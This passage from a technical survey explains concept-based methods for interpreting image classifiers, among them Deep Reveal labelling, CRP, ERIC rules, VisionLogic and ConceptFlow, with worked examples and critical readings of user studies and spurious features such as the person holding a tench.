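Each group then becomes a single heatmap, the cluster map. Its weight follows from the Grad-CAM formula, in which the heatmap (before ReLU) is the sum of all maps A multiplied by their weights w. Sort the terms of this sum by cluster, then multiply and divide each cluster's part by the cluster's total weight:

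```
Σ_k w_k A_k  =  Σ_i ( Σ_(j in C_i) w_j A_j )  =  Σ_i  W_i × M_i

cluster weight:   W_i = Σ_(j in C_i) w_j
cluster map:      M_i = ( Σ_(j in C_i) w_j A_j ) / W_i
```

The cluster map is therefore a weighted average of its members, and its weight is the sum of theirs. Three maps with two cells each are enough to check this:

```
map 1    weight 0.5    (4, 0)
map 2    weight 0.3    (8, 0)
map 3    weight 0.2    (0, 5)

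Grad-CAM:             0.5 × (4, 0) + 0.3 × (8, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 5) = (4.4, 1)

cluster of 1 and 2:   weight 0.8,  map (4.4, 0) / 0.8 = (5.5, 0)
cluster of 3:         weight 0.2,  map (0, 5)
sum of clusters:      0.8 × (5.5, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 5) = (4.4, 1)
```

Merging the maps preserves the combined heatmap however they are grouped. For example, putting maps 1 and 3 together also gives (4.4, 1), so the derivation does not show that the clusters make sense.

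The weight also leaves out how strongly the maps respond. If map 3 had an activation of 20 instead of 5, it would supply almost half of the heatmap's total (4 of 8.4 points), but its weight would still be 20%. The percentages in an INV are better read as the network's sensitivity to a cluster than as the cluster's share of the score.

A second cut-off removes whole clusters. A cluster must weigh at least a third as much as the heaviest one and at least half the average. With weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08, the first condition requires 0.133, so the last two clusters disappear. These are the averages over the 50 images, from the earliest of the nine layers to the last:

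| Layer | Clusters kept | Feature maps kept | Weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3, first | 4.3 | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| Block 3, second | 4.4 | 51.4% | 68.6% |
| Block 3, third | 4.8 | 46.2% | 65.2% |
| Block 4, first | 4.2 | 46.5% | 71.9% |
| Block 4, second | 4.8 | 44.9% | 72.1% |
| Block 4, third | 5.2 | 35.9% | 72.6% |
| Block 5, first | 4.6 | 30.4% | 73.8% |
| Block 5, second | 3.6 | 25.4% | 72.5% |
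| Block 5, third | 3.3 | 14.6% | 78.4% |

In the last layer, about 75 of the 512 maps (14.6%) hold 78.4% of the weight. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that importance is more concentrated in deep layers, which makes those layers easier to summarise. The table also shows that an INV omits between a fifth and a third of each layer's weight. Nobody names the discarded clusters, so a background cue with 12% of the weight, like the third cluster in the example, would not appear in the explanation.

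The method does not show evidence against a class either, because it drops maps with negative weights. In the master's thesis that first presented the method, *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach for Post-hoc Explainability*, De Santis and Bianchi went further and set all negative gradients to zero before averaging. A map that raises the score in one place and lowers it equally in another would then get a positive weight, whereas ordinary Grad-CAM would give it a weight of zero.

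### A guessing game that produces labels

The words come from a web game called Deep Reveal. The player sees only the region of a photograph that one cluster map highlights most. They guess the photograph's class from a random selection, then type which features revealed the class. A player who cannot tell may uncover more of the picture up to five times, losing points each time, and may then give up.

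Hiding the rest of the picture keeps players focused on the highlighted part. If they could see a whole soccer field, they might label a patch of grass "soccer field". Players type their own words because a list of options could suggest things they had not noticed.

The 210 players, mostly computer engineering students, labelled 1,954 cluster maps in Italian or English. In the thesis, De Santis and Bianchi report 9,968 raw answers, about five per map. They checked the translations by hand because literal translations can be wrong. For example, "Esso" is an Italian word for "it", but on a petrol pump it is a brand. They also merged synonyms by hand. The 2024 version automates the merging with Sentence-BERT, a language model that assigns similar lists of numbers to phrases with similar meanings. The program groups similar answers and names each group after its most central word.

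Each label's score is the number of times players gave it, minus 0.1 for each time those players uncovered more of the picture. A label given only by players who guessed the wrong class keeps a quarter of its score. Suppose three players type "steeple" for one of the church's cluster maps, and two of them had each uncovered more of the picture once. "Steeple" scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. If two other players type "cross" without uncovering more, "cross" scores 2, so "steeple" is the top label.

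Finally, the program merges cluster maps in the same layer that have the same top label and adds up their weights. In the thesis, this reduced the 1,954 maps to 1,192. The players' vocabulary therefore affects which concept looks most important. In the last layer of the church's INV, "cross" and "crucifix" remained separate although they refer to the same object. If "steeple" had a weight of 0.3 and the other two had 0.2 each, "steeple" would come first, but merging the synonyms would put "cross" first with 0.4.

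### What the labels describe

One of the church's cluster maps in the first layer of block 5 mainly highlights the sky, but players labelled it "steeple" and "cross". Bianchi and colleagues attribute this to the game, in which players try to guess the class. The sky helps little with that, so players look for more informative features and report those instead.

The scoring makes the problem worse. Suppose one player sees only sky, guesses "parachute" and types "sky". The label describes the region accurately but scores 0.25 because the guess was wrong. Three others uncover the picture five times, recognise the church and type "steeple", which scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. "Steeple" therefore beats "sky", even though it describes something the players found outside the highlighted region.

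Even a label that fits the region doesn't prove much about the filters. De Santis and Bianchi acknowledge that the network may not use the same features people use to classify an image. Players needed slightly less help with the cluster maps that had higher weights, which is a little evidence that the features overlap. But players could still label a region "steeple" when the network is responding only to the steeple's outline or its contrast with the sky.

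The players' knowledge also limits the method, as some said they could not name features they were unfamiliar with. Experts would know the terms, but Bianchi and colleagues warn that relying too much on experts could make the network seem more specific than it is. An ornithologist might type the name of a species' wing marking when the network detects only a white patch.

Labelling filters instead of single images would help with several of these problems. If people saw many images in which the same filters were active, they would have to find a word that fits them all, and "steeple" would not fit a parachute against the sky. Bianchi and colleagues propose this as future work, mainly because it would require players only once per network. Currently, every new photograph needs about 39 cluster maps and 200 answers, so the method is impractical for someone who has to check predictions as they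 arrive. Bianchi and colleagues also suggest letting a large language model write the labels, which would make the method somewhat less transparent. ABC does not use players at all.

### What people thought of the explanations

Bianchi and colleagues asked 165 people, 71% of them with a background in AI, to compare INV with three other local methods. Grad-CAM was one. LIME changes parts of an image and observes how the prediction changes, and SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the pixels using a formula from game theory. There was also a simplified INV, with only the last layer and one word per heatmap. Participants read a short description of each method, saw four of its explanations, and rated it from 1 to 7:

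| Method | Understandable | Useful | Trustworthy | Informative | Satisfying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 5.99 | 5.91 | 5.62 | 5.02 | 5.57 |
| LIME | 4.80 | 4.96 | 4.56 | 4.00 | 4.39 |
| SHAP | 4.95 | 4.87 | 4.66 | 4.14 | 4.18 |
| INV, simplified | 6.05 | 5.90 | 5.76 | 5.41 | 5.74 |
| INV | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.74 | 5.82 | 5.83 |

Informativeness was the only measure on which INV scored significantly higher than every rival, with 5.82 against 5.02 for Grad-CAM. On trustworthiness it led Grad-CAM by 0.12 points, which was not significant. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that their method is at least equal to Grad-CAM on the other measures. Finding no significant difference does not prove equality, but with 165 raters a large difference would probably have shown up.

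About half of the gain in informativeness comes from the simplified version. The rest comes from adding earlier layers and more words, and people may rate an explanation as more informative simply because it contains more. None of the questions had a right answer, so a participant who misunderstood an explanation could still give it a 7.

Kim and colleagues gave 50 people saliency maps from the networks trained on captioned photographs and asked whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. Participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

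For oversight, the choice of images is a bigger limitation than the choice of questions. The network had classified all 50 images correctly, so the survey only included explanations of correct answers. An overseer needs to notice wrong answers, and a trustworthiness rating of 5.74 would be worrying if people rated explanations of errors just as highly. Bianchi and colleagues suggest extending Deep Reveal to misclassified images, perhaps using only labels from players who made the same mistake as the network.

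### The tench and the person holding it

Bianchi and colleagues also use the labels to summarise a class. They take the top labels from one layer in all five images of the class and average the weights of the cluster maps that share a label. The average doesn't depend on how common a label is, so one that is a top label in a single image with a weight of 0.5 ranks above one that is a top label in all five with a weight of 0.3. De Santis and Bianchi describe these summaries as preliminary because five images may not represent a class.

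For "tench", the top five labels in the last layer included "eye" and "person". Bianchi and colleagues tested all five with TCAV, using 20 to 30 example images per concept, and all the scores were high and statistically significant. This partly makes up for the weakness of the labels, because the TCAV test uses new pictures of the thing each word names. "Eye" scored somewhat lower than its weight had suggested, possibly because other classes, such as the dog breed English springer, also have eyes. "Person" was important by both measures, which Bianchi and colleagues interpret as slight overfitting.

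Earlier research had found the same pattern in other networks. *Summit* (2019) presents a tool that maps which units matter for a class and how they feed into one another. For the class "tench" in InceptionV1, the early layers had many units for fingers, hands and people but none for fish. Fish units appeared only in a middle layer, and they covered the body and scales but not the eyes, face or fins. Most of the training photographs showed a person holding the fish. The class "lionfish" had no units for people, who rarely hold this fish because its spines are venomous.

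Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, found that human faces were highly relevant to "tench" in ResNet-101. They suspect the photographs caused this, because the network's design was different but the photographs were the same. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) changed images until a network classified them as "tench". Human fingers, and sometimes faces, appeared in the altered images.

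*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested whether a network needs a person in the picture to recognise a tench, using new photographs from Google Images, 40 of each kind. The network recognised 100% of the tench that people were holding and 98% of those in a net, but only 88% of those underwater. The gap between 100% and 88% is five photographs, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that the fish's surroundings matter more than the absence of a person. A reviewer who had seen only the label "person" might check every picture without one, when the network is more likely to fail on the underwater ones.

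A network can also make the opposite error and classify a photograph of an angler without a fish as "tench". *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tests for this error directly by collecting real photographs that contain the suspicious feature but not the object. For classes such as "hummingbird" and "freight car", networks consistently assigned these photographs to the class.

Newer models still have this problem. *SpurLens* (2025) tested five models that process both images and text, using a list of possible cues written by GPT-4. For "tench", the cues with the largest effects were reeds, a net, a dock and a fishing rod, and accuracy differed by 5.3 to 22 percentage points between images with and without the cue.

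### Letting an analyst steer the extraction

Zhao and colleagues made their finding about faces with ConceptExtract, a tool that lets one analyst do the work Deep Reveal divides among 210 players. The tool cuts images into segments, places segments with similar activations close together on the screen, and marks those from misclassified images. The analyst looks for a theme, picks four or five segments that show it and as many that don't, and trains a small classifier on the network's activations, which takes about 50 seconds. The analyst then corrects the classifier's confident mistakes and repeats the process until all the segments the classifier finds show the same thing. TCAV then measures how much the concept matters for each class.

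This avoids the main weakness of Deep Reveal, because the analyst knows what the whole image shows and doesn't have to guess its class. The name is also tested immediately on many other segments. But the analyst chooses where to look, so the method shares TCAV's risk of confirming what the analyst already suspects.

The approach can help people fix a network's errors. One network, which labels every pixel of a road scene, sometimes missed lost cargo in the shadow of a tree. An analyst built a "shadow" concept and found that the network did worse on images containing it. Zhao and colleagues then added artificial shadows to the training images. The overlap (IoU) between the network's predictions and the true cargo rose from 50.6% to 53.1%, and in a second network from 57.4% to 58.6%. These figures cover all test images, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from cargo in shadow.

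The tool is also limited by what the network has learned. In the road network, only about half of the top 50 segments for the concept "dogs" were correct, compared with about 90% when the same kind of classifier used activations from VGG-16. The road network had only learned to separate cargo, road and everything else, so its activations contained little that distinguishes a dog from other obstacles. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated ConceptExtract to one outside expert, who liked it, and they acknowledge that it still needs a full evaluation in practice.

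### Asking a crowd to describe what a heatmap highlights

Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, had crowd workers label saliency maps without a game. In their method, SECA, workers see an image with its saliency map, draw boxes around the highlighted things, and name and describe each one, such as "hair" with "short" and "black". A program merges similar terms and builds a table of the concepts people found in each image. SECA then uses statistical tests to look for concepts that go with a particular prediction.

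The main measure is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose workers find a face in the highlighted area of 80 of 100 images that the network classified as tench, and in 20 of 100 other images. Because the groups are the same size and the shares add up to 1, V is the difference between the shares, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The table also allows combinations of concepts, for example to check whether the network tends to label a vehicle that has stripes but no flashing light "ambulance" or "van".

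To test the method, Balayn and colleagues planted clues in photographs of pedestrians, such as yellow dates on the images of one gender and white dates on those of the other. SECA identified every planted clue, and "yellow year" had a V of 0.96. They also fine-tuned a network on only tench, great white sharks and lobsters, and used SECA to find that it associated tench with faces, grass and trees, and lobsters with plates. But for these tests, Balayn and colleagues labelled the images themselves, knowing which clues they had planted.

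When crowd workers labelled the fish images, only 48% of the resulting concepts matched those from the researchers' own labels, and they covered 61% of the researchers' concepts. Much of the mismatch was in wording, such as "oyster" where the researchers had written "shellfish". Workers were sometimes more precise, distinguishing several kinds of shark fin. The crowd found the main background clues, so it seems good enough for discovering that a network relies on people or plates, though less so for exact rankings.

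Asking a simpler question makes the answers easier to use. In *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), five workers per unit looked at the five images that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted. Instead of naming the unit, they decided whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. They judged 160 of the 1,160 unit-class pairs to be spurious, meaning that the feature was not part of the object.

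Because these judgements are about units, they also apply to new images, as Bianchi and colleagues hoped their labels would. Singla and Feizi used them to mark spurious regions in thousands of photographs, then added noise to those regions to test whether other networks relied on them. For the class "drake", noise in the spurious regions lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by more than 40%, while noise on the bird itself lowered it by less than 5%. The test doesn't require anyone to find the right word for a feature, but it can miss features that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender.

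In more recent studies, software usually proposes the concepts or names and people check them. In *CFM* (2026), crowd workers rated the consistency of 908 automatically extracted visual concepts, mixed with 92 random sets of images as a control. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) uses CLIP to choose names from a list of 20,000 common words, which people then judge. Human-written names may not be better than machine-written ones. In a small study of a language model's concepts in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), raters who did not know the source of the names preferred the machine's name to a person's with a probability of 0.62.

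## Tracing concepts to the decision with relevance scores and rules

Naming a filter correctly doesn't show how it combined with hundreds of others to produce a decision. A network that recognises tench may respond to faces, scales and reeds in the same photograph, and an overseer would want to know how much each counted and whether the answer depended on any one of them. TCAV tests only one concept at a time. Other methods try to describe the combination as shares of the class score, paths between layers or if-then rules.

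### Dividing the score among concepts

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) divides up the class score by working backwards from the output. Each unit receives a share of the score, its relevance, and passes it down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to the unit's own total. If input i has activation a_i and the weight from i to unit j is w_ij, then:

```
contribution of i to j:    z_ij = a_i × w_ij
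total input to j:          z_j  = Σ_i z_ij
relevance passed down:     R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j
relevance of i:            R_i  = Σ_j R_(i←j)
```

Each unit passes down exactly as much relevance as it receives, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the class score. But the result is a single heatmap in which the contributions of all concepts overlap.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which adds one step. At a chosen layer, CRP sets the relevance of all units except those of interest to zero, then continues downwards as before. The heatmap shows only the relevance that passed through those units.

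Suppose a tiny network has one input from the left half of an image and one from the right, a "fur" unit, an "eye" unit and a score for "dog":

```
inputs:         left = 2, right = 1
fur unit:       2 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 4
eye unit:       2 × 1   + 1 × 0 = 2
"dog" score:    4 × 2   + 2 × 1 = 10
```

Fur contributed 8 of the 10 points and eye contributed 2. The left input contributed 1 of the fur unit's total of 4, so the fur unit passes a quarter of its relevance to the left input and the rest to the right. The eye unit passes all of its relevance to the left input.

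| Relevance | Left | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all units | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| CRP, fur only | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| CRP, eye only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

LRP shows that the left half supplied 4 points. CRP adds that half of these came through fur and half through the eye.

The rule divides credit among a unit's inputs but does not measure what would happen if the fur were missing. It can also assign extreme shares. If a unit receives contributions of 5 and −4, the total is 1, so those inputs get 500% and −400% of the unit's relevance. CRP also works with modified rules that dampen such extremes, but then the shares depend on which rule the analyst picks.

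For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, CRP assigned the most relevance to a filter for dotted textures, which was active on the bird's body. Filters for red spots and black eyes had less relevance. CRP can also trace a unit's relevance to units in earlier layers. In VGG-16, a unit that seems to detect animals on branches supported the class "bee eater", and its relevance came mostly from units for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. Computing one explanation takes about as long as one backward pass through the network.

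### Choosing examples by relevance

Most methods illustrate a unit with the images that activate it most. CRP instead uses the images in which the unit is most relevant to a prediction, because a unit can be very active without supporting the class.

They found four filters in VGG-16 that all activate on buttons. For the class "remote control", the two filters for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth filter had little relevance to either class but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". ABC averages feature maps that respond to the same region, so it could merge these filters and lose the distinctions between them.

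Another example is a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. The images that most activated the responsible filters suggested that these filters detect white strokes. The images chosen by relevance showed that the network uses them mainly for white strokes in written characters. One of these filters, number 361, was also relevant to "whistle", "mop", "can opener" and several other classes whose photographs carry similar watermarks.

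The team then switched off the 20 most relevant filters in the watermarked area, one after another. They found that the watermark helped the network but did not determine its answer. Deleting filter 361 altogether would be risky, because the network also uses it to detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. A correction limited to the affected classes would be safer.

In a user study, 25 people per method judged whether a black border around an image had influenced a prediction. Only one of the two networks had learned to rely on the border.

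| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP did best, although its users still saw an influence that was not there in 27% of cases. The participants rated it the least clear of the five methods. Those who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing but reported the highest confidence, about 77%. The participants knew which flaw to look for, which an overseer often won't.

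### Having a language model write the explanation

CRP produces heatmaps, percentages and example images that someone has to interpret. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger et al., 2025) uses GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, to interpret them. GPT-4o first names the pattern that a filter's example images share. It then receives the original photograph, the predicted class, and the filter's heatmap and relevance, and explains how the pattern appears in the photograph and relates to the prediction. Finally, it condenses the explanations of the five most relevant filters into a paragraph without seeing the images again.

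For a lizard that VGG-16 classified as an American chameleon, the summary attributed 40.62% to "lizards", 21.29% to green leaves or stems and 8.14% to "circular holes or openings", which it matched to the animal's eye. The summary's five percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of the five filters' combined relevance, not of the whole score. A reader who doesn't know this will probably assume that the summary accounts for the entire prediction.

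For a photograph of a cheeseburger, the third most relevant filter had example images of wooden sticks, matches and pipes, and its heatmap highlighted the French fries. GPT-4o wrote that the fries resemble the sticks, and that they supported the prediction because people often serve them with cheeseburgers. CRP's output supports the resemblance, but the explanation of why the network uses the filter is GPT-4o's guess. Removing the fries from the photograph would at least show whether the prediction depends on them.

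The instructions encourage such guesses. If the concept is not visible in the highlighted region, GPT-4o is meant to consider whether the two often occur together, and associations that are not typical of the class are allowed. GPT-4o may also answer that a concept is unrelated to the prediction, which could expose a fault in the network. But because it is given the predicted class, and a language model can find a plausible link between almost any two everyday objects, it could make a wrong prediction sound reasonable.

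Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the explanations of eight ImageNet photographs. These are the shares who agreed with each statement:

| Statement | Most relevant concept | Other four concepts |
|---|---|---|
| The description fits the example images | 94% | 70–77% |
| It identifies the highlighted area | 85% | 52–58% |
| The account of the concept's presence is reasonable | 92% | 58–63% |
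| The account is useful for understanding the prediction | 92% | 56–58% |

Participants found the summaries helpful in 75% of answers, but only 33% rated them as more helpful than the separate descriptions. In 83% of answers, they agreed that the summary contained only information from those descriptions. This suggests that the last step adds little new information, but these ratings don't cover the previous step, where GPT-4o supplied the link between fries and cheeseburgers.

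Kůr and colleagues conclude that the results are promising for building trust. However, none of the questions measured trust or addressed whether the network was right. A useful control would give GPT-4o the heatmaps and filters of a different photograph and test whether people still found its account reasonable.

### Following concepts between layers

CRP can follow relevance from one layer to another, but someone has to name the units along the way by looking at their example images. *ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) starts with a fixed list of concepts, ordered from simple to complex, and estimates how each filter relates to each concept.

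For every filter, the method generates an image of the pattern the filter has learned and lays it over the input image. The network then processes the combined image, and an attention module scores how well each part of the result matches each concept on the list. The average scores are the filter's concept attention. They describe how the whole network responds to an image containing the filter's pattern, not what the filter itself outputs. Because the attention module is part of the network and trained with it, the method can't explain an ordinary network without changing it.

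ConceptFlow next compares filters in neighbouring layers. Suppose an early filter's attention to "cornered shape" rises and falls across many images in step with a later filter's attention to "digit 7". If their rank correlation is strong enough, ConceptFlow draws a path from the first concept to the second. It also divides each row of correlations by its sum to produce a transition matrix. If "cornered shape" has correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with three later concepts, these become probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

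Correlations of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 would give practically the same probabilities, so the matrix alone doesn't show whether a connection is strong or negligible. The method also ignores the sign of a correlation, so a concept that suppresses another looks the same as one that supports it. Two concepts can also be correlated because both occur in pictures of the digit 7, without one leading to the other.

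Mu and colleagues tested the method on two small tasks with hand-labelled concepts. A three-layer network separated odd from even digits with 99.6% accuracy, and a five-layer network separated carnivores from herbivores with 83.9% accuracy. For the digit 7, the paths led from "vertical stroke" and "curve" to "cornered shape" and then to "digit 7". For seals, they led from colours and fur to body parts and then to the animal, but also included "quadrupedal".

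Mu and colleagues tested whether the paths matter by deleting connections between filters. In the digit network, when they removed connections with concept paths, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, after nearly 30% of the connections were gone. When they removed connections without concept paths, accuracy was still about 60% after nearly 95% of them were gone. This is good evidence that the paths identify important connections in that network, but not that the concepts on the paths are the right ones.

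The animal network gives weaker evidence. Deleting connections with paths lowered accuracy to 40%, while the other deletions lowered it to about 60%. Mu and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that they disrupted the network's ability to reason about concepts. But the two classes are split 60 to 40, so a broken network that always gives the same answer will score either 60% or 40%.

### Turning filters into logical rules

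Rules such as "a crowd and no grass means a street" are easier to read than a matrix. In *ERIC*, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) extract such rules by reducing each filter to true or false for each image. They add up the absolute values in the filter's feature map and count the filter as true if the sum exceeds its average over the training images.

In the following example, one filter responds to crowds and another to grass. For the first photograph, the crowd filter's feature map has the values 4, 0, 3 and 2, which add up to 9.

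| Photograph | Crowd (average 6) | Grass (average 4) | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, true | 1, false | street |
| 2 | 8, true | 2, false | street |
| 3 | 0, false | 3, false | forest road |
| 4 | 7, true | 10, true | desert road |

A program then fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answers from the true and false values. Here, it can split the photographs first by crowd and then by grass. Each path through the tree is a rule:

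```
crowd and not grass   →  street
crowd and grass       →  desert road
not crowd             →  forest road
```

A new photograph with sums of 12 for crowd and 3 for grass would satisfy the first rule. So would one with 6.1 and 3.9, although both of its sums are borderline. "Not grass" means only that the grass filter responds no more than average, so the picture may still contain grass.

Townsend and colleagues trained VGG-16 on sets of three kinds of road scene and extracted rules from its last convolutional layer. The best result was for desert roads, forest roads and streets, where the rules were right for 90.3% of test images and the network for 94.7%. There were 25 rules, which used at most 33 of the layer's 512 filters. The worst result was for driveways, forest roads and streets, where accuracy was 90.9% for the network and 69.6% for the rules. The researchers named each filter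 by looking at the ten images for which its activations had the highest sums.

Similar accuracy does not prove that the rules reproduce the network's answers. For desert roads, forest roads and highways, the network was right 81.5% of the time and the rules 81.4%, but they could still disagree on 37% of the images if they made their mistakes on different ones. A more informative measure is therefore what these studies call fidelity, the share of images on which the rules and the network give the same answer.

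The rules can still help explain errors. Both the network and the rules classified one forest road as a desert road. The matching rule required grass and the absence of three kinds of tree feature, and the photograph showed grass beside the road but few trees. Townsend and colleagues point out that people wouldn't reason this way. For example, inferring a street from a crowd and the absence of grass makes sense only for a network trained solely on streets, forests and deserts.

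Longer rules match the network better but are harder to read. Extracting rules from several layers at once lowers accuracy and makes the number of conditions grow exponentially. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a related method, NeSyFOLD, that produces rules with exceptions. Training the network so that only a few "elite" filters respond strongly to each class often shortens NeSyFOLD's rule sets by more than 60% without a loss of accuracy. But the rules then explain the specially trained network, so this approach doesn't help explain one already in use.

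### Finding filters that occur together

Rules can also come from the kind of analysis that shops use to find products people buy together. In *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas use Grad-CAM to find the image patches that matter most for a prediction. For each patch, they list the filters with the highest total activation, along with the predicted class. An algorithm then finds sets of filters that appear together in at least half of the lists.

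In the paper's example, filters 92, 274 and 288 appear together in four lists, three of which belong to "Siberian husky". The rule "92, 274 and 288 → Siberian husky" therefore holds for 75% of the lists that contain all three filters. The method ranks rules by this percentage, called the confidence, multiplied by how common the combination is.

Meynen and colleagues tested whether the filters matter by setting them to zero. Removing about ten filters per class lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 71.6% to 45.7%, while removing ten random filters left it at 71.4%. In ResNet-50, whose last layer has four times as many filters, accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 68.6%. An older method lowered VGG-16's accuracy to 50.5% by removing 5.4 filters per class, so part of the new method's larger drop comes from removing more filters.

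Many sets of filters respond to several classes. Two filters in ResNet-50 respond to four breeds of dog, which makes sense, but another set responds to both fish and ambulances. The rules identify such sets but do not show what the images have in common. The rules also contain only active filters, so they cannot express that a class depends on the absence of something.

### Grounding rules by changing the image

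Neither approach tests which part of an image makes a condition true. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisionLogic, which tests this by altering the image. VisionLogic was developed for both convolutional networks and transformers, and it works on the features that feed directly into the final classifier.

In the revised version, the first step is to find a small set of features that is enough to produce the prediction. The program sorts the features by their contribution to the predicted class, then adds them one by one to the scores of all classes until the predicted class leads. Suppose the network predicts "fox", and three features contribute as follows:

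| Feature | To "fox" | To "dog" | Running total, fox to dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 7 to 5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 9 to 6 |

The program stops after B, so the explanation is "A and B → fox". C also supports the answer but does not appear. Features that count against "fox" come last in the order, so they will rarely appear either. For ResNet-50, the median explanation contains one feature.

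Each feature then becomes a condition with a threshold. The threshold is the feature's lowest activation among the training images of that class for which the program selected it, and it stays the same for new images. In ResNet-50, 99.5% of the features selected on new images already had a condition for the predicted class, and 98.9% of those met the threshold. These figures show that the conditions carry over to new images, but they don't measure how well the rules predict the network's answers, because the program already has the prediction when it selects the features. The first version used its rules as a classifier, and with the convolutional network ConvNeXt it classified 67.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly.

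To find what a condition refers to, the program draws boxes around the areas that a heatmap links to the feature and blurs them. It accepts the boxes if the activation then falls below the threshold, and otherwise tries larger areas. People then look at accepted regions from many images and name what the regions have in common, such as "fox ears". One feature of ResNet-50 responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular.

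This is stronger evidence than overlap or correlation, because changing the image changes the feature. But in ResNet-50, where blurring switched off 116 of 129 conditions, the median region covered 46% of the image. Blurring randomly placed boxes of about the same size as the program's candidates switched off 105. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from blurring a large part of the image rather than the right part. In a vision transformer, the median region covered 24% of the image.

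The threshold also means that a small drop can switch a condition off when a much larger one does not. With a threshold of 2, a drop from 2.1 to 1.9 switches the condition off, but a drop from 10 to 3 does not. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that blurring can itself disturb the network. Even so, people in their user study found the explanations more useful than those of ACE and CRAFT.

### Comparing rules for two lung conditions

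Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied ERIC to chest X-rays. They trained some networks to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and others to detect COVID-19. All were VGG-16 networks with the "elite" training described above. Rules with at most three conditions came very close to them. The first row shows a simpler task that they used to illustrate the method:

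| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Same answer as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female face | 93.0% | 87.3% | 91.1% |
| Pleural effusion or healthy | 95.4% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| COVID-19 or healthy | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

To interpret the conditions, the researchers averaged each filter's ten strongest feature maps into a "fingerprint" showing where it responds. This works because the X-rays are all frontal, so the heart and lungs are in roughly the same place. They then grouped similar fingerprints and matched the groups to four anatomical regions. For pleural effusion, 66% of the fingerprints fitted none of the regions and went into a group labelled "redundant".

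The team used the same four regions to describe the filters in both tasks. In a rule for pleural effusion, all three conditions came from filters in anatomical regions, and the researchers linked them to features such as the outline of the heart and fluid near the diaphragm. A rule for COVID-19 had two conditions about haziness in the lungs, but its third came from a filter in the redundant group. After comparing the X-rays that had the highest and lowest values for this filter, the researchers concluded that it measures how grey the image is.

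Greyness has no medical justification as a sign of COVID-19. It may have helped because the COVID-19 images came from one collection and the healthy ones from another, a risk that Ngan and colleagues acknowledge. In the pleural effusion task, both classes came from the same collection, so differences between collections could not help distinguish them. An overseer who saw only the accuracy of 98.6% would have no reason to suspect a problem.

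It is less certain that the network depends on greyness. When the researchers switched off all the redundant filters in the COVID-19 networks, accuracy hardly changed. Other filters may carry the same information, or the tree may use greyness because it predicts the network's answers without influencing them. The 99.7% agreement doesn't establish whether the network depends on greyness. The researchers also assigned the medical meanings themselves and left work with clinicians for future research, so their judgements of which concepts are justified need checking.

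### What each form hides

Suppose a dial and a watermark appear together in most training photographs of safes, and the network can recognise a safe by either one. CRP would divide the score between them, which reveals the watermark but not that the dial alone would have been enough. A decision tree gains little from testing two conditions that are nearly always true together, so ERIC's rule might mention only the dial, hiding the watermark's influence, or only the watermark, wrongly suggesting that the network needs it. VisionLogic would also leave one out if the other was enough for the safe class to win. Pattern mining would probably list both without measuring their importance, and ConceptFlow could show the watermark only if someone had included it in the list of concepts.

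The methods also differ in how they treat evidence against a class. CRP can show it as negative relevance, as with the keyboard filter and the remote control. ERIC's rules can include "not grass", but this may reflect a pattern in the training images rather than a filter that lowers the score. VisionLogic and pattern mining mostly list evidence for the answer, so a prediction that only narrowly beat the alternatives can look as secure as one with no evidence against it.

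## Checking that extracted concepts match what the network computes

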